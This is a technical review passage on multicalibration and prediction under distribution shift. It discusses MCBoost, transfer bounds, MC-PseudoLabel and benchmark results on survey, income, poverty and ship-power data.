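Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US surveys linked to death certificates. The source was NHANES, with 20,050 adults, and the target was NHIS, with 19,738. They estimated the share of people who died within 15 years from inputs such as age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and general health. The mix of people differed a great deal between the surveys. The death rate was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, and people aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of the source but 6.8% of the target.

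The researchers trained a random forest on the source and adjusted it with MCBoost, using ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) as the auditor. They also estimated the death rate in 12 demographic groups of the target. Each group is an extreme shift of its own, since the density ratio is zero for everyone outside it. These are some of the errors in percentage points, where a plus sign means that the estimate was too high:

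| Group | True rate | Source rate, unadjusted | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Adjusted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | +8.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 65–69 | 45.5% | +3.1 | −4.2 | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| White | 18.7% | +18.6 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
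| Black | 18.9% | +4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

Across all 12 groups, the average size of the error was 1.1 points for the adjusted forest, 2.1 for the unadjusted forest and 2.0 for propensity weighting. Fitting a separate propensity score for each group reduced the average for propensity weighting only to 1.7. The adjusted forest's largest error was 2.2 points, while each of the other methods was off by more than 4 points in at least one group. A forest trained on source data weighted to resemble the target had the smallest error for the whole population, 0.35 points, but its average error across the groups was 2.1 points, no better than the unadjusted forest's.

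The adjustment made the estimates worse for people aged 75 or over and for those aged 18 to 24. For the younger group it gave a death rate of 4.0%, when the true rate was 2.2% and the unadjusted source rate was 3.8%. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The smallest ethnic category had only about 310 people in the source, so the standard error of its death rate is about 2 percentage points.

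The test conditions were also favourable. Both surveys covered US adults in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so people with the same recorded characteristics probably had similar death rates in both. This is much less certain for two countries, or for two hospitals that treat patients differently.

### When the shift is extreme

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the shift. The source was 31,319 online interviews with volunteers, collected by the Pew Research Center, and the reference population was 20,000 cases from high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election. They fitted a propensity score between the two samples and raised its odds to a power q, so that odds of 2 to 1 became 8 to 1 at q = 3. They used three kinds of score: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with pairwise interactions between inputs,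 and a decision tree.

The unadjusted forest's bias grew with q. Propensity weighting remained almost unbiased, but its estimates varied widely, as expected when a few source cases receive most of the weight. Limiting the extreme scores made the estimates steadier but increased the error under the strongest shifts.

The forest adjusted with ridge regression had errors about as low as those of propensity weighting, with reasonable variance. The forest adjusted with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift but had considerable errors under both logistic shifts. Both versions used the same source data and starting model, so their different results come from the class of functions used for the adjustment.

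### What accuracy requires

Calibration on the target doesn't guarantee accurate predictions there, and neither does a low loss on the source. Suppose a predictor is off by 0.5 for a group that makes up 1% of the source. This error adds 0.0025 to its squared loss on the source, but 0.25 on a target made up entirely of that group.

Wu and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is nearly optimal on every target in a given set if the class of grouping functions meets two conditions.

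The class must be closed under the shifts to ensure that the predictor is still multicalibrated after the shift, and not merely calibrated. Closure means that multiplying any grouping function in the class by any of the density ratios gives another function in the class. Suppose the target consists only of patients over 70. For the predictor to be calibrated for diabetic patients in the target, the class must contain the group of patients who are both over 70 and diabetic.

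The class must also be rich enough to capture any substantial variation in risk. If, in any target, the true probabilities have a squared loss at least γ lower than the best constant on a set of cases that isn't too small, some function in the class must also beat that constant by γ on the same set. This is an approximate form of the condition that Globus-Harris and colleagues gave for a single population, but here it must hold in every target.

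If f returns m different values and its multicalibration error on the source is at most γ⁶/(256m²), then on every target in the set

squared loss of f ≤ lowest possible squared loss + 3γ.

The error in this condition is the squared weighted residual, averaged over the level sets. With 20 prediction values and γ = 0.05, the error may be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, and confirming that would take trillions of cases. The theorem then guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. It explains why multicalibration can preserve accuracy, but it can't be used to certify a real model.

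### Targets outside the class and several sources

A real density ratio will seldom belong exactly to the chosen class. Ye and Li give a bound for such targets that allows any function h that boosting can build, including sums of many trees. For predicted probabilities, the error in the target's average outcome is at most the sum of

- the error of propensity weighting with the weights h/C,
- the root mean square distance between the true density ratio and h/C,
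- α/C, where α is the multicalibration tolerance on the source.

The constant C scales h to make it comparable to a density ratio. If h marks a group and the target consists only of that group, C is the group's share of the source, and the first two terms are zero. With α = 0.005, the bound is 0.01 for a group that makes up half of the source but 0.25 for one that makes up 2%. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the target is made up of people who are rare in the source. The same reasoning applies to predicted quantiles, where the error is the difference between the intended and actual share of outcomes below the prediction.

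For several sources, the bound averages the target's distances from each source. Ye and Li state it for a predictor that is multicalibrated on the pooled data, but that isn't sufficient. Suppose the weighted residuals are +0.02 in one hospital and −0.02 in another of the same size, so they cancel in the pool. If C is 0.5 for the first hospital and 0.25 for the second, dividing by C gives +0.04 and −0.08, which no longer cancel. The bound holds if the predictor is multicalibrated within each source.

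Comparing the sources separately also has a drawback. If one hospital treats only adults and the other only children, neither covers a target that includes both, so the bound for several sources doesn't apply. The pooled data do cover that target, and an analyst can treat them as a single source.

Ye and Li tested MCBoost on shifts that simple groups don't describe. In one, the target was the 20% of cases with the lowest product of two standardised inputs. In another, the weights followed a bell shape around one point. MCBoost clearly reduced both the average bias and the squared error when its auditors were decision trees, but achieved little when they were constants or linear functions.

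They suggest flexible auditors, such as trees, as a safer default when little is known about the coming shift. But in the voting experiment, trees did worse than ridge regression when the shift was logistic. People who know which shifts are likely, such as a move to an older population, should give the auditor functions that can represent those shifts, as Ye and Li also advise.

### Using unlabelled data from the target

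The methods so far adjust the predictor before anyone has seen the target. Someone who already has records from the target, but no outcomes, can do more. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studies this situation for classifiers, which answer yes or no. He starts from a standard bound that compares a classifier h with a class F of other classifiers, such as linear rules:

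target error of h ≤ source error of h + λ + discrepancy.

The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. The discrepancy uses only inputs. Each classifier in F disagrees with h at some rate in each population, and the discrepancy is the largest increase in that rate from source to target.

The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in F achieves. It is large if no classifier in F works well in both populations, for example because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Calculating λ requires outcomes from the target, so nobody can know it in advance. Reweighting the source data to reduce the other two terms is therefore risky, because it may increase λ without anyone noticing.

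Stavropoulos removes the source error from the bound by using a different training goal, the shift multiaccuracy error. It is the largest value, over all classifiers g in F, of

(share of target cases where h and g disagree) − (share of source cases that g gets wrong).

Both shares can be estimated without target outcomes. To see why this helps, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. On a target case, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most as often as g is wrong on the source, plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Adding g's error on the target gives

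target error of h ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error.

The shift multiaccuracy error is in turn at most the ordinary multiaccuracy error on the source plus the discrepancy. Training can make the ordinary multiaccuracy error very small, which leaves a bound of about λ plus the discrepancy.

But a lower bound doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose 70% of outcomes are yes in both populations, the inputs don't help predict them, and F contains only "always yes" and "always no". Then λ is 0.6 and the discrepancy is zero. "Always yes" has an error of 0.3 and a classical bound of 0.9. A classifier that answers yes at random 70% of the time has a multiaccuracy error of zero and a bound of 0.6, but its actual error is 0.42. It does protect against a change in the outcomes. If every outcome in the target were no, it would be wrong 70% of the time, while "always yes" would be wrong every time.

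This approach doesn't assume that the outcome rates given the inputs stay fixed, because λ accounts for any change in them. But λ is the unknown part of the bound, so a user can't compute the bound for a particular target without further assumptions.

### Where the guarantees fail

A density ratio outside the class can cause an error that is easy to miss. In the previous section, a constant prediction of 0.3 was multicalibrated on age and diabetes, although the true rate was 40% for patients who were either over 70 or diabetic but not both, and 20% for the rest. Suppose that 40% of the target's patients are over 70 without diabetes, 40% are diabetic but not over 70, 10% are both over 70 and diabetic, and 10% are neither. The true rate in the target is then 36%, so the prediction is too low by 0.06.

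In both the source and the target, half of the patients are over 70 and half are diabetic, so comparing these shares would reveal no change. The density ratio is 1.6 for patients with exactly one of these characteristics and 0.4 for patients with both or neither. No sum of a constant, a fixed amount for being over 70 and a fixed amount for diabetes can produce these values.

No choice of grouping functions helps with kinds of patients who don't occur in the source. If the source hospital treats only adults, no weighting of its cases can represent children, and the predictions for them depend entirely on how the model extrapolates. Propensity weighting has the same limitation. If children make up 10% of the target, their predictions can increase the error in the estimated average outcome by as much as 0.1. This problem can be detected from the target's inputs before any outcomes are known.

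A change in the outcome rates given the inputs is harder to notice. If the rate among younger patients is 0.3 in a new hospital instead of 0.2, a prediction of 0.2 is too low for them whatever the mix of ages. Predictions also become too low if the records leave out age and the share of older patients rises, because patients with identical records then have a higher average risk. Weights based on the inputs alone can't represent either change, so they would have to depend on the outcome as well.

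## Calibration when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes

Analysts know the outcome of every case in the source data, so weights used only on those cases can depend on the outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore extend multicalibration to grouping functions h(x, y) of both the input and the outcome. The predictor f(x) still uses only the input, so a hospital can apply it to new patients.

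### Weights that depend on the outcome

In the earlier example, two hospitals each had 1,000 patients with a score of 0.9, and 850 of these patients were ill in the first hospital and 950 in the second. Suppose the patients' records look alike in both hospitals. Then weights based on the inputs equal 1 for every patient, and the score passes every multicalibration test described so far.

The outcomes contain the missing information. The first hospital has 850 of the 1,800 ill patients (47%) but 150 of the 200 healthy ones (75%). Dividing these shares by the hospital's 50% share of all patients gives a density ratio of 0.944 for ill patients and 1.5 for healthy ones. With these weights, the average residual in the pooled data is

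0.9 × 0.944 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.9) = −0.05,

which is exactly the error of the score in the first hospital.

In general, f is multicalibrated on a class H with tolerance α if, for every h in H, the average over the scores v of

(E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v])²

is at most α. The average weights each score by how often it occurs in the source. In the example there is only one score, so the error for the first hospital's density ratio is 0.05² = 0.0025.

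Under covariate shift, weighting the source by the density ratio of the inputs gives the target's total residual at each score, but only because the outcome rates given the inputs stay fixed. Weighting by the joint density ratio of inputs and outcomes gives this total under any change, provided that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source.

### Why no remapping helps much in any target

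Suppose H contains the density ratio of every target that matters, and f is multicalibrated on the source with tolerance α. Wu and colleagues prove that for each of these targets P and every recalibration map k,

E_P[(Y − f(X))²] ≤ E_P[(Y − k(f(X)))²] + 2√α.

The proof starts from the weighted residuals on the source. Their average squared size is at most α, so their average absolute size is at most √α. This average absolute size equals the expected calibration error (ECE) on the target, by the weighting identity. Expanding the square, as in the earlier proof about the post-processing gap, shows that a map can lower the loss by at most twice the ECE.

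The factor of 2 in the published bound is unnecessary. The best map lowers the squared loss by the average squared difference between the scores and the true rates. No difference exceeds 1, so this average is at most the ECE, and the bound improves to √α. Even this bound can be much larger than the actual improvement. For the two hospitals, the published bound is 0.1 and the sharper one is 0.05, but the best map for either hospital lowers the loss by only 0.0025.

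The theorem compares f only with remappings of its own scores, so a predictor that uses the inputs differently could still do much better in a particular target. Wu and colleagues point out that when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, there is generally no single predictor that is the most accurate in every target.

### Approximate calibration and approximate invariance

Wald and colleagues linked exact calibration in every environment to exact invariance. Wu and colleagues allow for small errors. Call a predictor invariant with tolerance ε if no map of its scores lowers the squared loss by more than ε in any environment. Let H contain the density ratio between each environment and the pooled data, and let D be the share of the pooled cases that come from the smallest environment. Then:

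- A predictor that is multicalibrated on the pooled data with tolerance α is invariant with tolerance 2√α.
- A predictor that is invariant with tolerance ε is multicalibrated on the pooled data with tolerance √(ε/D).

The theorem also covers a representation Φ(x) followed by a function that turns it into a prediction. The first statement requires this function to give different predictions for different values of Φ, since otherwise Φ could contain information that the prediction doesn't use.

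The first statement follows from the previous theorem. The second needs a correction, because the published proof divides by √D where the lemma requires D. For squared loss, a direct argument gives a tolerance of ε/D. The best map in an environment lowers the loss by the average squared calibration error there, so this average is at most ε. Weighting the pooled cases to represent the environment multiplies this average by at most 1/D.

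When ε is smaller than D, as it should be in practice, the direct bound ε/D is smaller than the published bound √(ε/D), so the published bound is correct but loose. In the two-hospital example, where ε is 0.0025 and D is 0.5, the published bound is 0.071, the direct bound is 0.005, and the true error is 0.0025. The published bound can fail when ε exceeds D. Suppose an environment supplies 1% of the cases, its scores occur nowhere else, and they are all off by 0.2. Then ε is 0.04 and the multicalibration error is 4, while the published bound is 2.

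For environments with recorded labels, the condition is the same as calibration in each environment, because weighting the pooled cases by an environment's density ratio reproduces that environment's distribution. The new formulation is more useful for populations without their own data, because an analyst who can describe how such a population might differ can add its density ratio to H.

Multicalibration with outcome-dependent functions requires one predictor to work in both hospitals without the patient's hospital as an input, whereas separate recalibration uses a different map for each hospital. If the records look the same in both hospitals but the outcome rates differ, no single predictor can return the correct rate in each.

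### When no useful predictor qualifies

If the grouping functions use only the inputs, the true probability of the outcome given the inputs is always a predictor that qualifies. When the functions also use the outcome, there may be no predictor that qualifies.

The simplest such function for a yes/no outcome is h(x, y) = y, which gives ill patients a weight of 1 and healthy patients a weight of 0. Only ill patients then count, so the predictor must give every ill patient a score of 1. If it must also be calibrated without the weights, no healthy patient can have a score of 1. Only f(X) = Y, which predicts every patient's outcome with certainty, meets both conditions. Such a predictor almost never exists in practice, because real inputs rarely determine the outcome completely.

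In the published version of their paper, Wu and colleagues claim that h(x, y) = y and calibration together force f(X) = Y. Their June 2024 preprint left out calibration, but the first condition isn't enough by itself, because a predictor that always returns 1 also satisfies it.

This limit affects a very common kind of shift, such as when an illness becomes rarer but symptoms stay the same among ill patients and among healthy ones. The density ratio is then a constant plus a multiple of the outcome y. In an earlier example of such a shift, the illness rate fell from 50% to 20%, which reduced the true illness rate among people with a score of 0.9 to 69%. No imperfect predictor can stay calibrated through this change, whichever features it uses.

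If f is calibrated on the source, the largest class it can satisfy consists of all grouping functions h(X, Y) that are uncorrelated with Y among cases with the same score. This is because the weighted residual at a score v equals the covariance between h(X, Y) and Y among the cases with that score. For yes/no outcomes, the condition means that ill and healthy patients with the same score must have the same average weight. The two-hospital score fails because its average weights are 0.944 and 1.5.

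The allowed functions form a linear space, since sums and multiples of functions that are uncorrelated with the outcome are also uncorrelated with it. Wu and colleagues prove, for continuous functions and densities, that the density ratios of all the distributions on which f stays calibrated span this space. This generalises the earlier result that a predictor calibrated in several environments is also calibrated in any linear combination of them.

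### The trade-off between accuracy and invariance

A choice of grouping functions amounts to a choice of which changes the predictor must survive. Wu and colleagues show what this costs in an example with two inputs:

Y = X1 + noise,  X2 = Y + noise.

X1 causes the outcome, and the outcome causes X2. If X1 and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables, the most accurate predictor on the source is (X1 + X2)/2, with an expected squared error of 0.5.

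Now let the grouping function be h(x, y) = y − x2. It gives more weight to cases where X2 is low relative to the outcome, as in an environment where the relation between the two has changed. The product of this function and the residual of (X1 + X2)/2 averages 0.5, so (X1 + X2)/2 isn't multicalibrated. X1 is multicalibrated, because its residual is the first noise term and the grouping function depends only on the second.

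Predicting Y with X1 alone instead of (X1 + X2)/2 doubles the squared error on the source, from 0.5 to 1. But if X2 equals −Y plus noise in a target, the error of the average rises to 3.5, while the error of X1 stays at 1.

In general, suppose an analyst divides the inputs into stable features Φ, such as signs of infection, and the remaining features, such as technicians' marks. The largest class for the best predictor based on Φ has two parts. The first contains functions of Φ and the outcome, and multicalibration on it ensures that the squared error on the source is no higher than that of the best predictor based on Φ. The second describes changes in how the remaining features depend on Φ and the outcome, and multicalibration on it ensures invariance across environments that differ only in this way.

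Moving a feature into Φ allows more functions of Φ, which helps accuracy, but permits fewer changes in the remaining features. No such changes remain to guard against if Φ contains every input, while the best predictor based on Φ is a constant if Φ contains none.

Leaving a feature out also has a cost for groups that depend on it. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) considers a predictor that uses only a summary Z of the inputs and gives the correct average outcome at each value of Z. The inputs keep their distribution, but the outcomes can change in any way, and the predictor adapts each time. The largest possible multicalibration error for a group, measured by absolute instead of squared residuals, is

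E[μ(Z)(1 − μ(Z))],

where μ(Z) is the share of cases at Z that belong to the group. If 20% of patients at every value of Z are diabetic, the maximum is 0.16. The error reaches this value if all diabetic patients and no others become ill, because the predictor then returns 0.2 for everybody. It is guaranteed to be zero only if Z reveals who belongs to the group.

### How MC-PseudoLabel works

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, starts with a trained model and repeats these steps:

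1. Round the model's predictions to a fixed set of values, which divides the training cases into level sets.
2. On each level set, regress the outcomes on the grouping functions.
3. Use the fitted values as new labels, called pseudolabels, for the training cases.
4. Refit the model so that it predicts the pseudolabels from the inputs alone.
5. Calculate how much lower the squared error of the pseudolabels was than that of the rounded predictions, and stop when this gap no longer falls.

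If the grouping functions use only the inputs, the fitted values in step 3 are already a usable predictor. The refitting in step 4 then changes nothing, and the algorithm is LSBoost, the boosting method described earlier. If the grouping functions depend on the outcome, the fitted values do too, and step 4 is necessary because the outcome is unknown for a new patient.

The example with X1 and X2 shows how this removes a spurious feature. The model starts as (X1 + X2)/2, and the grouping functions are X2 − Y and a constant. On each level set, the regression gives the fitted values 0.6·X1 + 0.6·Y, in which X2 no longer appears directly. The model can't use Y, so it replaces Y with the best prediction from both inputs, (X1 + X2)/2. The result is 0.9·X1 + 0.3·X2. Some of X2's influence has returned, but less than before, and each further round reduces it:

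| Model after | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Squared error on the source | Squared error if X2 = −Y + noise | Gap to the next pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.300 |
| Round 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.94 | 0.091 |
| Round 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 0.026 |
| Round 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.007 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error on the source rises in every round. In LSBoost this would be a sign of failure, but here invariance requires giving up some accuracy on the source.

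MC-PseudoLabel is post-processing only in a broad sense. It starts with a finished model and needs no data from the target, but step 4 retrains the model. Someone who can see only a model's scores can fit a recalibration map but can't run this algorithm.

The extra computation is modest. Wu and colleagues divide the scores into at least 10 intervals of equal width and add more as long as 90% of the cases fall in intervals with at least 30 cases. Each regression in step 2 is therefore a small linear one. No run in their experiments took more than 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

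### What the algorithm certifies

The gap in step 5 measures how far the current model is from multicalibration. If the gap is at most α/B, the model is multicalibrated with tolerance α on every grouping function whose square never exceeds B. As with LSBoost, this is because the regression in step 2 would have lowered the squared error by more than α/B if the violation were larger.

With two environments of equal size, no density ratio exceeds 2, so B is 4. A gap of 0.0001 certifies α = 0.0004. Under the published bound, no map can then lower the loss by more than 0.04 in either environment. If one environment supplies only 10% of the cases, B is 100 and the same gap allows an improvement of up to 0.2. The certificate applies to the data used in the regression and to the estimated density ratios, and either may misrepresent the real environments.

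Nothing guarantees that the gap will become small. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for outcome-dependent functions only when the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal. The proof also assumes unlimited data, no rounding and a model that starts as the best predictor on the source. Even specifying the theorem's class of grouping functions requires knowing which features are stable.

Under these conditions, each round multiplies the influence of the spurious features by about M, the share of the outcome's remaining variance that they explain once the stable features are known. The algorithm therefore needs more rounds when the spurious features explain more of this variance. In the example, M is 0.5, so reducing the influence of X2 a hundredfold takes about 7 rounds. With M = 0.95, it would take about 90.

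Outside this setting, MC-PseudoLabel can stall even though a useful multicalibrated predictor exists. In the earlier example with two yes/no inputs, the predictor based on X1 was calibrated in both training environments, and the density ratios depended only on whether X2 agreed with the outcome. The pooled predictor gives each pair of input values a different score, so all the cases on a level set have the same X2, and knowing whether X2 agrees with the outcome reveals the outcome.

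The regression in step 2 therefore reproduces the outcomes perfectly, the pseudolabels equal the original labels, and refitting returns the pooled predictor. Apart from rounding, the gap stays at 0.109, which is that predictor's squared error. A user would at least notice that the algorithm had certified nothing. Wu and colleagues analyze only regression and leave classification to future work, and this example suggests that their method will not extend to classification automatically.

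### Where the grouping functions come from

In practice, nobody gives the analyst a list of density ratios. If the source data include environment labels, Wu and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which environment a case comes from, given its inputs and its outcome. The density ratio is then

p_e(x, y)/p_S(x, y) = P(e | x, y)/P(e),

where P(e) is the environment's share of the pooled data. For the two hospitals, a perfect classifier would give the first hospital a probability of 47% for an ill patient and 75% for a healthy one, which leads back to the weights of 0.944 and 1.5. The grouping functions are all linear combinations of the classifier's probabilities.

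Without environment labels, the analyst has to guess which hidden groups exist. One common assumption is that a simple model makes larger errors on minority groups. Wu and colleagues therefore use functions of the form

h(x, y) = a·(s(x) − y)² + b,

where s is the simple model and a and b are any constants. These functions can represent a target with more of the difficult cases.

Difficult cases aren't always evidence of a hidden group, and the functions can also violate the feasibility limit. Suppose the simple model gave the same predictions as f. The squared error would then be uncorrelated with the outcome at a given score only if the third moment of the residuals were zero, as it is when they are symmetric around zero. This can be a reasonable assumption for a continuous outcome, but for a yes/no outcome it is true only at scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

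### Tests on income, poverty and ship power

Wu and colleagues compared MC-PseudoLabel with other methods on three regression tasks.

ACSIncome uses census data from California to predict personal income. The training environments are science, protective services and education jobs, and the test environment is the military. Average incomes are similar in all four, but the correlation between income and weekly working hours is 0.38, 0.51 and 0.59 in the training environments and −0.30 in the military.

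In PovertyMap, the household wealth task described earlier, the training environments are urban and rural areas. The measure is the lower of the correlations between predictions and outcomes in the two areas. The VesselPower task is to predict a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data, with simulated outcomes. Its training data have no environment labels, and the test data differ in time and wind speed.

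For each method, the researchers tried random combinations of settings and chose the best on held-out source data. On ACSIncome and VesselPower, they tried 20 combinations and repeated the whole selection three times. On PovertyMap, they ran 12 experiments for each of five divisions of the countries and averaged the results over the divisions. The table below gives the main results, with standard errors in brackets. The first and last columns show root mean squared error, so lower is better.

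| Method | ACSIncome, error | PovertyMap, correlation | VesselPower, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 (0.009) | 0.48 (0.06) | 1.92 (0.23) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.466 (0.002) | 0.38 (0.07) | not tested |
| CLOvE | 0.455 (0.005) | 0.46 (0.09) | not tested |
| Best other method | 0.457 (0.008) | 0.47 (0.10) | 1.69 (0.20) |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 (0.009) | 0.50 (0.06) | 1.61 (0.20) |
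| Ordinary training on target data | 0.332 (0.001) | 0.71 (0.05) | 1.18 (0.01) |

MC-PseudoLabel has the best average on all three tasks among methods that use no target data, but only its lead on ACSIncome is clearly larger than the noise. There, it leads CLOvE, the calibration penalty described earlier, by about 2.6 standard errors. On VesselPower, it leads ordinary training by about one standard error and the best alternative by much less. On PovertyMap, the differences are well within the spread. Some of that spread comes from differences between countries that affect every method, so comparing the methods within each division of the countries would be more precise.

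The last row shows how much room for improvement remains. MC-PseudoLabel closes 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on target data on ACSIncome, 42% on VesselPower and 9% on PovertyMap.

The correlations on PovertyMap are low partly because the measure is demanding. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary model with a similar architecture reached a correlation of 0.830 over all places in ten held-out countries. Much of that correlation probably comes from distinguishing urban places from rural ones, which does not help to rank places within either type of area.

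ACSIncome also suits the method unusually well. The correlation between income and working hours varies across the training environments and reverses in the test environment, much as the spurious input's correlation with the outcome does in the two-input example. Average incomes hardly differ between environments, which avoids a simple shift in outcome rates, under which no imperfect predictor could stay calibrated. The three repetitions used different random seeds but the same test occupation, so they don't show how the method would do on other occupations.

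### Choosing settings without target data

MC-PseudoLabel has no parameter for balancing accuracy against invariance, which may be a practical advantage. With CLOvE, the developer has to set the weight of a penalty, and the best weight depends on a shift that the developer hasn't seen. When Wu and colleagues chose settings using target data, CLOvE's correlation on PovertyMap rose from 0.46 to 0.51, slightly above MC-PseudoLabel's 0.50. On VesselPower, one of the alternatives also overtook MC-PseudoLabel, with an error of 1.49 against 1.52.

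A test on simulated, normally distributed data gave similar results. Nine inputs caused the outcome, and a tenth depended on it with a coefficient of 1.25 or 0.75 in the training environments and −1 in the test environment. For most alternative methods, the test error fell and then rose as their extra parameter increased. MC-PseudoLabel had about the same error as these methods at their best settings.

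On VesselPower, the researchers also compared errors on source and target data across many trained models. Source error explained 96% of the variation in target error for MC-PseudoLabel, 50% for ordinary training and between 60% and 74% for the other methods. If such a close relation held generally, developers could choose settings using source data alone. But the result comes from one dataset, and a few very poor models can be enough to produce a high percentage.

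None of these comparisons measures calibration in the new environment. The correlation on PovertyMap would not change if every prediction were twice as large, and the squared error on the other tasks combines calibration with sharpness. The results therefore support the claim that the method can improve accuracy after some shifts, but they test the remapping guarantee only indirectly. A direct test would fit a recalibration map on outcomes from the new environment and measure how much it lowered the loss.

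### Related evidence from 2025 and 2026

Independent tests of MC-PseudoLabel are hard to find, and later studies mostly address related problems. Ye and Li, for example, prove their transfer result only for covariate shift.

In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler condition of multiaccuracy under major shifts. They measured calibration in the large, which compares the average prediction with the average outcome. Across two experiments, post-processing reduced the mean error on the target populations by an average of 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. Multiaccuracy uses groups defined by the inputs, so these gains did not require outcome-dependent functions.

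*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) comes closer to the problem of changing outcome rates. The researchers trained models of disease recurrence on one group of patients at a time and tested them on the others. They used a published meta-analysis to weight the training cases, adjusting either for concept shift alone or also for differences in the mix of patients. Among patients treated only with surgery, weighting improved average calibration on the other groups for three of the five training groups. Weights for concept shift alone tended to do better, probably because the data on the mix of patients were noisy. The models' ranking of patients barely changed, so most of the benefit was of a kind that a recalibration map can also provide when outcomes from the new population are available.
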